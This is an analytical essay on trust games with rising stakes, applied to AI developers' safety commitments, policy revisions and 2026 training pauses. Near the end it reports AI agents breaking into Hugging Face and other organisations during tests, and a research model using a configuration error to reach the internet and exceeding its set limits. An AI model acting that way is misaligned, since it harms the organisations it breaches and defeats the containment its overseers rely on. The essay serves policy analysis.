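Rising stakes can also help people who don't want to betray each other. Suppose four people can each put 10 into a project. If all four pay, each gets 20 back. Otherwise, those who paid lose their money. Each person wants to pay if the chance that the other three will pay is above one half. If one of them thinks each of the others will pay with probability 0.75, the chance that all three will is only 0.42, so she keeps her money. After a few successes with smaller sums, she might raise her estimate for each person to 0.8, which makes the chance 0.51,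 so she pays.

Andreoni and colleagues cite experiments by Kamijo, Ozono and Shimizu (2016), which found that rising stakes can help players in coordination games and in games where people pay for a shared good. They also cite Weber (2006), who found that groups coordinate better if they start small and grow slowly.

When a slow start succeeds in a coordination game, it shows that starting small can build confidence. It provides little evidence about how to deal with a bad partner, because in such a game someone who expects the others to contribute gains nothing by holding back, however large the project becomes. Shared goods are closer to the trust game, since a person can enjoy them without contributing.

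The order of the stakes can also affect how willing people are to trust. Andreoni and Samuelson describe an experiment by Binmore and others in which people were more likely to trust a randomly chosen stranger when they had to risk small amounts before large ones than when the order was reversed. Starting small therefore helps if most strangers are honest, but it can lead people to trust strangers who are waiting for the large amounts before they cheat.

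### Gradual trust against all or nothing

Most of these experiments compare one path of stakes with another. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) tested whether people do better when they can build trust gradually than when they must choose between full trust and none. They ran 48 sessions with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. Each student was either a trusting party or a partner throughout, and met a series of people in the other role. In the gradual game, the trusting party could choose no, low, medium or high trust. The table shows what each side earned per round in the baseline version.

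| Trust | She earns if he honours it | He earns if he honours it | She earns if he betrays it | He earns if he betrays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 15 | | |
| low | 32 | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| medium | 44 | 36 | 12 | 72 |
| high | 56 | 42 | 0 | 80 |

The all-or-nothing game had only the first and last rows. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so her discount factor was 0.75. The partner's payoffs also shrank by a third each round, so his discount factor was 0.5.

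A partner who cares only about money should honour low trust if he expects medium trust next. Compared with no trust, he gains 27 by betraying low trust now, or 7 + 0.5 × 57 = 35.5 by honouring it and betraying medium trust a round later. Once she offers medium trust, he should betray her, one step before the peak. That gains him 57, while waiting for high trust is worth 21 + 0.5 × 65 = 53.5, because the last step up is too small to justify the wait.

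The students behaved roughly like this. In the first round of the baseline version, 59 per cent of human partners honoured low trust, 29 per cent honoured medium trust and 24 per cent honoured high trust. If those who honoured medium trust would also have honoured low trust, about 30 per cent of partners were honest at low stakes only. In a questionnaire afterwards, many partners said they had honoured low trust in the hope of getting more. But about 40 per cent betrayed even low trust at the first opportunity, so starting small exposed many bad partners early.

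Between 54 and 69 per cent of the trusting parties, depending on the version, started small without prompting by choosing low trust in the first round. Over the first two rounds, about half of them acted as they would in equilibrium, compared with the 11 per cent expected from random choices.

Kartal and colleagues ran both games in four versions, which differed in how risky full trust was. In every session, one partner in eight was a computer that always honoured trust, and everyone knew this. In the baseline, a trusting party who offers full trust loses 24 to a bad partner and gains 32 a round, or 128 in all, from one who never betrays her. To break even, she needs at least 24/152, or 16 per cent, of partners to be honest. The last two columns show joint earnings on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full trust, always honoured).

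| Version | Honest partners needed for full trust | Gradual game | All-or-nothing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Betrayal costs her more | 26% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Good conduct earns her less | 33% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Good conduct earns her less, and three partners in eight always betray | 33% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Gradual trust raised joint earnings only in the last version, where the three extra cheats were also computers. It lowered joint earnings in the baseline, and the differences in the other two versions were small enough to be due to chance.

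The main reason is how many people were willing to trust at all. In the all-or-nothing game with the extra cheats, 61 per cent of trusting parties offered no trust in either of the first two rounds. In the gradual game with the same cheats, only 27 per cent refused in the first round, and nearly all the others began with low trust. Without the option of starting small, most of these relationships would never have begun. But in the baseline, only 22 per cent refused full trust when it was the only option, so there the chance to start small mostly led people to offer less trust than they would have without it.

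### What caution costs, and who pays

A worked example with the baseline payoffs shows how starting small can earn the trusting party less than offering full trust at once. Suppose 30 per cent of partners always honour trust and the others care only about money. The trusting party can offer full trust immediately, or commit to raising it from low to medium to high as long as her partner behaves well. The table shows what each side can expect to earn beyond what they would earn with no trust.

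| | Trusting party | Good partner | Bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust at once | 21.6 | 54 | 65 |
| Low, medium, then high | 27.8 | 31 | 35.5 |

She is right to be cautious, since the gradual path is worth 6.2 more to her. But it leaves the average partner 27.6 worse off, so the two sides together lose about 21. She doesn't take that loss into account when she chooses.

Whether it should worry anyone else depends on whose losses count. Three quarters of the partners' loss falls on bad partners, who get less from their betrayals. Kartal and colleagues' measure of joint earnings includes what human partners gained by betraying trust, but not what computer partners gained. This matters a good deal in the baseline, because one betrayal of full trust gives the pair 80 in total, about twice what they earn with no trust. If we leave the gains from betrayal out of the example, her gain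 of 6.2 compares with a loss of 6.9 to good partners, weighted by their share of the population, so caution and full trust give almost the same total. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that gradual trust can reduce joint earnings than that it harms honest people on balance.

Kartal and colleagues found another drawback of the gradual game, which they had not expected from the theory. Trusting parties earned significantly more in the gradual game only in the version with extra cheats. In theory, having more options should never leave a trusting party worse off, provided that her partner behaves the same way. But human partners who received full trust in the first round tended to honour it more often in the all-or-nothing game than in the gradual one, although they faced the same choice in both.

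Kartal and colleagues offer two explanations. Partners who are tested often may infer that others expect them to cheat, and so care less about being honest. Or the intermediate levels of trust may make people think harder about strategy and notice that betrayal pays. The gap developed during the sessions, so it may also reflect the different experiences partners had had by then. Whatever the cause, a formal probation may make partners behave worse than they would have without one.

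Immediate full trust is still not a good idea where others are already testing. In the gradual games, trusting parties who followed the equilibrium path did best, and those who offered full trust until a betrayal did worst of all the common types. The same strategy did reasonably well in the all-or-nothing games, except in the version with extra cheats.

Small lenders face this problem because their first loans are often too small to be much use to an honest borrower. Carlson (2018), in *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets*, studied a lender in Africa that made loans by mobile phone, starting at $10 or less. For two short periods, the lender relaxed its rules without announcing it, so that some people who would normally have got a second loan of $10 got $20 instead. This reduced default on the second loan by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of about 5 per cent, but raised the share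 of borrowers who eventually defaulted by 8.6 points, from an average of about 51 per cent. This is what one would expect if some borrowers were waiting for a larger loan before defaulting, but Carlson can't see their motives, and some may have defaulted later because they couldn't repay the larger sums. New borrowers whose first loan was $10 instead of $5 were about 6 to 8 points more likely to default on that loan, but no more likely to default eventually.

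### What the laboratory leaves untested

The relationships in these experiments lasted only two stages in Wisconsin, three periods in the online experiment and an average of four rounds in Vienna and Konstanz. The paths that Hua and Watson calculate can take 80 periods or more. A bad partner who has to behave well for that long may get bored, grow careless or come to like the work. He may also become better at deceiving. None of these experiments could show which is more likely.

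Because the relationships were so short, the stakes had to rise steeply. In the online experiment they doubled, tripled or quadrupled each period, whereas the critical growth rate in many of the earlier examples is only a few per cent a period. The experiment with constant stakes supports the idea that most bad partners betray early if they expect no growth. But these experiments don't show whether real people can tell growth of 4 per cent from growth of 7 per cent and act on the difference, as the waiting condition assumes.

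The sums were also small. The most that a student in Wisconsin could give a partner in one stage was worth $1.80, and students in Vienna and Konstanz earned about €33 for the whole session. Someone who keeps his word over a few euros might break it for a fortune, and someone who cheats in a game might be horrified by the thought of ruining a person. The experiments measure how people respond to the ratio between early and late stakes, but not how they respond when the late stakes are enormous.

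Players also had more practice and better information than most people do outside a laboratory. They met one partner after another, and Kartal and colleagues left out the first ten relationships in each session because behaviour was still changing. In two of the experiments, players knew exactly how many of the others the experimenters had made honest or dishonest. A government deciding whether to trust a foreign power usually gets one attempt, and it isn't told how likely that power is to be honest.

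Finally, every player made his own decisions and kept what he earned. In an organisation, the people who would have to carry out a betrayal often wouldn't profit from it, and some may refuse or warn the other side. Leaders can also leave before the stakes peak, and their successors may not feel bound by promises they didn't make.

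## Estimating the model's quantities for AI developers

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they list the dangerous abilities they will test for and state what they will do if a model has them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many of these promises as if-then commitments, because they require action only when a model reaches a stated threshold. Amazon, for example, promises not to release a model that crosses one of its thresholds unless suitable safeguards are in place.

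Writing a framework costs little, and testing a model costs little compared with training it. Until a model reaches a threshold, a developer can keep every promise and still release on time. After that, the developer may have to delay a release or stop training, and the cost of doing so grows with the business. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17.0 billion a year later. A promise that cost it a tenth of its revenue would have cost $140 million in the earlier quarter and $1.7 billion in the later one.

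A developer's record therefore starts with promises that are easy to keep and moves to harder ones, much as a new employee's file starts with small assignments. The waiting condition can help judge what the early part of the record shows. But for AI developers, several of the quantities in that condition are little more than guesses, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### What the quantities stand for

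| Quantity | For an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Trusting party | the public and its government, and also customers, staff and rivals who rely on the promise |
| Stakes (a) | how much depends on the promise, which grows with what the models can do and how widely people use them |
| Good conduct (z) | what a year of being trusted brings in, less what keeping the promise costs |
| Betrayal (x) | the one-off gain from breaking the promise, such as a lead over rivals that kept theirs |
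| Harm (c) | what a broken promise costs everyone else |
| Impatience (r) | the yearly cost of waiting, including the chance that a rival overtakes the developer |

Both z and x compare the developer with one that never made the promise. While keeping the promise demands little, z is probably positive, because customers and staff like a company they can trust. Once the promise requires a long delay, the developer can easily lose more from the delay than it gains from being trusted, and z turns negative. Over a whole year, the gains may still exceed the losses. Assuming that z is negative therefore favours early exposure.

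If keeping the promise loses money, financial incentives alone can't make a developer good. A good developer must then have leaders who would count harm to others as their own loss, or who don't see a delay for safety as a loss.

The harm from a betrayal, c, determines how sure the public should be that a developer is good before relying on it, though it doesn't affect when a bad developer breaks its promise. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Suppose the public discounts at 0.05 a year, so that a good developer is worth 20 years' gains to it. If the harm is 100 times a year's gain, the public needs to be 83 per cent sure that the developer is good before trusting it fully. If the harm is 1,000 times a year's gain, the public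 needs to be 98 per cent sure.

The interest rate a developer pays gives a lower limit for r. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5 per cent. An r of 0.3 corresponds to that yield plus a roughly 20 per cent chance each year of being overtaken or otherwise losing the opportunity.

### Three measures of growth

A bad partner waits if the stakes' growth rate, g, is higher than r − z/x. So if keeping the promise costs a developer money, the developer breaks it early only if a year's compliance costs more than (g − r)x, where x is the one-off gain. Nobody publishes a figure for g, but the growth rates of three things that may grow along with the stakes give a range for it.

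Capital spending is growing the slowest of them. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) compares the planned $725 billion with $410 billion the year before, which is a continuous growth rate of 0.57 a year.

The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, grows much faster. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) puts the doubling time at about four months, which is a continuous growth rate of 2.1 a year.

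The third measure is Anthropic's run rate, a projection of annual revenue from about a month's sales. Anthropic put it at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. It reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and $81 billion by the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic’s potential record IPO draws orders for six times the shares available*. The continuously compounded growth rate was therefore about 3.4 a year up to July and about 0.9 after that, averaging 2.6 over the ten months.

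The table shows the results with r = 0.3. Its last column uses a hypothetical developer that would gain $30 billion by breaking its promise and would lose $2 billion for every month it delays a model.

| Measure of growth | g per year | A bad developer breaks early only if a year's compliance costs more than | Delay per year in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 0.57 | 0.27 times x | 4 months |
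| Anthropic's run rate, August to October 2026 | 0.9 | 0.6 times x | 9 months |
| Length of tasks | 2.1 | 1.8 times x | 27 months |
| Anthropic's run rate, ten months to October 2026 | 2.6 | 2.3 times x | 35 months |

At the two fastest rates, keeping its promise would have to delay the developer's models by more than twelve months each year before it preferred to break the promise early. At the rate up to July, 3.4, compliance would have to cost 3.1 times x. On these numbers, a bad developer keeps its promises as long as the fast growth lasts, even when compliance is costly.

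In practice, the costs of keeping a promise come in lumps, when a model reaches a threshold. Suppose thresholds come a year apart, and at each one the developer either pays the whole cost at once or breaks its promise. If the gain from a breach, currently x, grows as fast as capital spending, a breach next year is worth 1.31x after discounting. The developer will then pay up to 0.31x to keep its promise for another year. If the gain grows as fast as the length of tasks that models can complete, the developer will pay up to about 5x.

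When compliance costs money, a bad developer breaks its promise before growth stops completely. If a year of compliance costs it as much as x, it does so once growth falls below 1.3. If Anthropic's run rate were a good measure of the stakes, growth would have fallen below 1.3 in the summer of 2026. A costly promise kept after that would be better evidence of good intentions than one kept in the spring. But a developer might have taken the slowdown for a pause. In October alone, growth was at a yearly rate of about 1.6.

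### What would change the answer

The results depend heavily on the assumption about r. A bad developer breaks its promise early if a year's compliance costs more than the multiple of x shown in the table. "Any" means that any cost is enough.

| r | g = 0.57 | g = 0.9 | g = 2.1 | g = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | any | any | 1.1 | 1.6 |
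| 2 | any | any | 0.1 | 0.6 |

An r of 1 corresponds to a chance of about 60 per cent a year of losing the opportunity. Keeping the promise can itself raise that chance. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its own research, according to thezvi's reading of its prospectus. A developer that believes this and has promised to stop at a threshold may think it will soon lose its chance to profit from breaking the promise.

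The gain from breaking a promise may also grow more slowly than any of these measures. A model that can do tasks eight times as long needn't be eight times as tempting to release too soon. If the gain only doubles each year, g is 0.7, and a compliance cost of 0.4 times x is enough to make the breach happen earlier.

Costs may also grow faster than gains. Suppose compliance now costs a tenth of x a year, and this cost grows at a rate of 0.9 a year while the gain grows at 0.57. A bad developer with r = 0.3 then breaks its promise after about three years. By then the gain is about six times its current size and still rising.

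A developer's decision, like any partner's, depends on the growth it expects. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic told investors it did not expect its revenue to "continue to grow at comparable rates". Companies have legal reasons to be cautious in IPO filings, so Anthropic's leaders may privately expect faster growth.

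### Where the trust game fits badly

The stakes for AI developers rise because the technology improves and companies compete, not because the public sets them. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), about 1,200 employees of AI companies write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Commenting on the letter, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI thinks it is in the interest of each of them to go as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off with slower progress (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*).

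Long-term contracts add to the pressure. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts Anthropic's spending commitments at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic would owe most of this money even if it held back a model. So a government that wanted to lower the stakes would have to interrupt a business that has already committed the money to its suppliers.

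A developer's aims may also change. In November 2026 Anthropic became the first major developer of frontier models to sell shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the new shareholders have little control, because an independent trust elects most of the directors and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters. thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So whether the company keeps its promises depends mostly on a small group of people, some of whom may leave or change their minds.

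A developer can also revise its promise before keeping it would require a sacrifice. It then has a clean record because it never had to choose between making that sacrifice and breaking the promise. A count of broken promises will miss this, so an observer also needs to compare the old wording with the new. But some revisions are sensible, because developers wrote the early frameworks before they knew what the tests would show. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which discusses trust and commitment among AI agents, warns that binding commitments can leave people without recourse when the stakes are high.

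Finally, a broken promise ends the relationship in the trust game, but a government or a customer may have to keep dealing with the developer because it has no alternative. A bad developer then has less reason to wait before breaking a promise. Suppose that compliance costs nothing and that the developer can break a promise now, next year or both times. If the gain grows as fast as the length of tasks, a breach next year is worth 5.9 times as much as one today, after discounting. The developer then breaks its promise both times if it has at least an 83 per cent chance of still being trusted after the first breach. If the gain grows only as fast as capital spending, a 24 per cent chance is enough. A forgiving public would therefore find out early which developers break their promises, but would continue to depend on them.

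### If one developer pulls far ahead

A developer might one day have a system so capable that nobody could compete with it or restrain it. Breaking a promise would then bring the largest gain, and, as in the last period of a relationship, no one could punish the developer afterwards.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, describes a race towards a critical point at which AI's ability to create better AI takes off like a nuclear chain reaction. He is worried about survival, not broken promises, but a company that reached that point well before the others might also no longer need a good reputation. Rijo reports that Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Meeting that definition is far from being beyond anyone's control, but it makes the question of whether a leading company would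 still need its reputation less remote.

If everyone knew when the last period would come, Kreps and Wilson's reasoning would apply, and a large c makes their result much bleaker. Suppose that a betrayal harms the public 100 times as much as one generation of models benefits it, and that the public can only trust a developer fully or not at all. With four generations left, the public should trust developers only if at least 96 per cent of them would keep their word to the end. If only 10 per cent would, it should trust them only while more than 230 generations remain. Nobody knows when the last period will come, but a developer would probably see it coming before outsiders did.

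The natural reply is that even a company far ahead of its rivals would still have to deal with courts, staff, customers and investors, though how much each could do is a separate question.

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but a company can't pay more than it has. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that advocacy groups have already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Moran puts Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading at around $2 trillion, so it could cover at most a fifth of $10 trillion in damage. Insurance might not cover the rest, since Anthropic warns that it might not be able to insure against such an event, as International Business Times reports.

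Employees can refuse to carry out a betrayal or warn others about it. The number who signed the letter shows that many are uneasy about the speed of development, though signing a letter is much easier than refusing an order. A company also needs its staff less once AI does most of the research.

Customers can leave if a rival offers something nearly as good, which is unlikely if one developer is far ahead. Investors can sell their shares or pressure the directors, but they may also profit from the breach. All of these people have the most influence while the developer still needs their work or money, and a decisive capability would reduce that need. So the reply is more convincing for a company that is slightly ahead than for one that is far ahead.

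### Slowing down, staged access and penalties

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it doesn't ask for a pause now. The people who signed it disagree about the tools. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form they should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing may do more harm than good, but would still rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the general idea in statements to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

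Slower development lowers g. The invented developer would gain $30 billion from a breach and loses $2 billion for each month of delay. If the gain doubles every four months, the developer waits no matter how long the delays are. If the gain doubles only once a year, it breaks its promise early when it has to delay its models by more than about six months a year.

But if all developers slow down together, rivals are also less likely to overtake one that keeps its promise, and fewer of its customers leave during a delay. Suppose that r falls from 0.3 to 0.13 and the cost of a month's delay falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. The developer would now break its promise early only if keeping it required 17 months of delay a year, so it waits. A joint slowdown therefore makes promises easier to keep for both good and bad developers. It gives everyone more time, but their good conduct during that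 time is weaker evidence of their intentions than if each had slowed down alone.

A complete pause is different, because it has an end. Moran reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that slowing down for "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risks if developers used the time to make their systems safer. Suppose the invented developer expects its gain to double as soon as a pause ends. It would keep its promise for up to about ten months if it paused alone, and for up to about 20 months if everyone paused, with the lower r and the lower cost. But a breach may be more tempting while rivals are standing still, as undercutting a cartel is during a boom. If the developer could gain $45 billion during a joint pause instead of $30 billion, the limit would fall back to about ten months.

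Under staged access, a developer first offers a powerful model to a few approved users and then to more. If a government decides when each stage begins, it regains some of the control that the trusting party has in the trust game. Access can still expand too quickly. Going from 1 per cent of users to all of them in a year means a continuous growth rate of 4.6 per year, faster than any of the measures above. Staged access also does not limit what a developer does with the model inside the company.

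Penalties lower x, but their effect depends on whether they grow with the stakes. Suppose the invented developer's gain grows as fast as capital spending, with r back at 0.3. Without a penalty, the developer breaks its promise early if compliance costs more than about $8 billion a year. A fixed fine of $15 billion raises that threshold to about $13 billion, because waiting postpones the fine. A fine of half the gain lowers the threshold to about $4 billion. If the fine is always larger than the gain, the developer has no reason to break its promise, but it may still withdraw the promise openly if keeping it costs more than the trust is worth.

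## What AI developers did when commitments became costly

AI developers made their first joint safety promises when keeping them required little sacrifice. In July 2023 several leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and others signed up later. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect them against theft and report publicly on what the models could do. None of these promises included a level of danger at which a company had to hold a model back.

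*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the companies on public evidence that they did what they had promised. OpenAI has the highest score, 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, 13 per cent. The six highest scorers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which all score at least 60 per cent and are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A low score may mean that a company did little or only that it published little. The commitments were often vague and the White House set up no way of checking whether companies kept them, so more than two years later outsiders still knew little about what the companies had done.

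The companies with the most to gain from a good reputation in advanced AI thus scored best. We would expect this if they were sincere, but a bad developer waiting for larger stakes would also take care to keep promises that demanded little. The scores are better evidence of how much each company valued its reputation than of why it did.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more demanding on paper. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Keeping that promise could require a company to give up its next product. However, each company sets its own thresholds and can change them later.

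### A pledge withdrawn before it came due

Anthropic had published such a framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and has revised it many times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to apply safeguards called ASL-3. These were meant to prevent misuse of the model and its theft by non-state attackers.

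If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy also let Anthropic use simpler measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that, it would withdraw the model, or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the problem was theft. It would not train anything as capable in the meantime: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

This promise came due in May 2025, when Anthropic began to apply ASL-3 as a precaution, which was its policy when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. In the post announcing the next version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it managed this alone and at reasonable cost. But on 14 May 2025 it had also narrowed the promise, so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that run the models. Anthropic explained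 in its list of changes that the danger came mostly from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, and Anthropic made the change publicly, but it made the promise easier to keep in the same month it came due.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

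For the most dangerous models, what Anthropic recommends for all developers differs greatly from what it promises to do itself. If a model could help a team of experts make a biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that its developer be required to make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal it. For its own models, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early.

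Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Tests had also been less conclusive than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes RAND's highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic says that defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet would have gone against the spirit of the policy, so it changed the policy before its models reached the levels that required them.

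thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now release a model whenever its own arguments seem reasonable to it. But he prefers an open break to a silent one, especially a silent one just before a release.

The old policy already had an exception that weakens Anthropic's argument about rivals. A footnote in the 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without taking equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared, having to pause alone, had not yet arisen, so it could have kept the pledge and used the footnote if that changed. The footnote would not have helped, though, if no company could have put the safeguards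 in place alone and no rival had yet reached the threshold.

A better argument for the change is that a developer that must stop at a threshold has a reason not to find that it has reached it. Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause if the safeguards were in place, but crossing later ones might have. The new policy instead requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers create anyway, it has to say so, and if that argument plays a major role, its board and the independent trust must approve the report.

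### What withdrawal does to the record

A developer can profit from a promise without breaking it by withdrawing it in time. Suppose being trusted is worth $3 billion a year to the developer, and keeping the promise costs $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second and $4 billion in the third. Because it would lose money in the third year, the developer withdraws the promise at the end of the second, with a net gain of $3 billion. A developer that cared only about safety might withdraw at the same moment if it had concluded that pausing alone would do no good.

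A developer that openly revises a commitment warns the public to rely on it less, so the revision isn't a concealed betrayal. Customers can then take their business elsewhere, and employees can leave. The warning is less useful to the public as a whole, because the public doesn't control how fast the stakes rise.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two cases. It defines these roughly as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them.

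Anthropic's two promises to delay apply when a delay would set it back least, either because no rival is close enough to overtake it or because all its rivals bear the same burden. But a company with a clear lead also needs its reputation least, so the first promise covers the situation in which a bad developer would be most tempted to break it. Keeping it then would be much better evidence of Anthropic's trustworthiness than anything in the record so far. However, Anthropic would have to decide for itself whether the situation had arisen, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

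Anthropic's other new targets are goals rather than commitments, and it intends them to be "ambitious, yet achievable". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic reached one of them on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was for an automated system to find ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. This work is useful, but a developer that chooses goals it expects to reach will usually have a good record of reaching them, whatever its motives.

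Anthropic had revised the policy four times in under five months by the time *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Some of the revisions made it stricter. Since April the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and has had to approve the choice of reviewers. Another revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and Anthropic did pause later that year.

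### Pauses and withheld models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face made the attack public. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

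An earlier promise by OpenAI probably required some of this. The 2025 version of its safety framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for models at the highest danger level, Critical. By early August, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the pause came after a public break-in, so it is hard to say what OpenAI would have done if the break-in hadn't happened.

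In September OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level but still began to release it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The framework called for safeguards, and OpenAI presumably reduced its sales to security firms by restricting the model. It could still sell Astra's other abilities to everyone else.

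Later that month a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

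OpenAI also shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its policy promised delays only for highly capable models. That promise did not yet apply, because Anthropic was still saying in the autumn that it might soon have such a model.

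On 30 November Anthropic went further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The extra six weeks were for new security systems and moving technical staff to safety work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" and said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to any particular risk or incident.

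| What the developer did | Had it promised to? | Did a public incident come first? | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training (August) | probably, in part | yes | two weeks of some training, longer for its largest run |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and riskier training (August) | not under its promise to delay | yes | several weeks of some work |
| OpenAI restricted Astra (September) | yes | yes | some sales of cyber tools |
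| OpenAI paused its most advanced training (September) | unclear | yes, in the summer | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | unclear | yes, but with other models | a planned release |
| Anthropic delayed its next model and paused general releases (November) | no | yes, but months earlier | six weeks of training, and sales during a pause of unstated length |

### Would carrying on have paid?

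A pause is evidence that a developer isn't waiting for the peak only if the developer would have gained by carrying on. In several of these cases, it might not have. If OpenAI had continued training in September with a faulty barrier between its models and the internet, it would have risked another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. It has already told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A model that oversteps its limits is also hard to sell to companies that would have to give it access to their systems. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, whether or not it cared about its promises.

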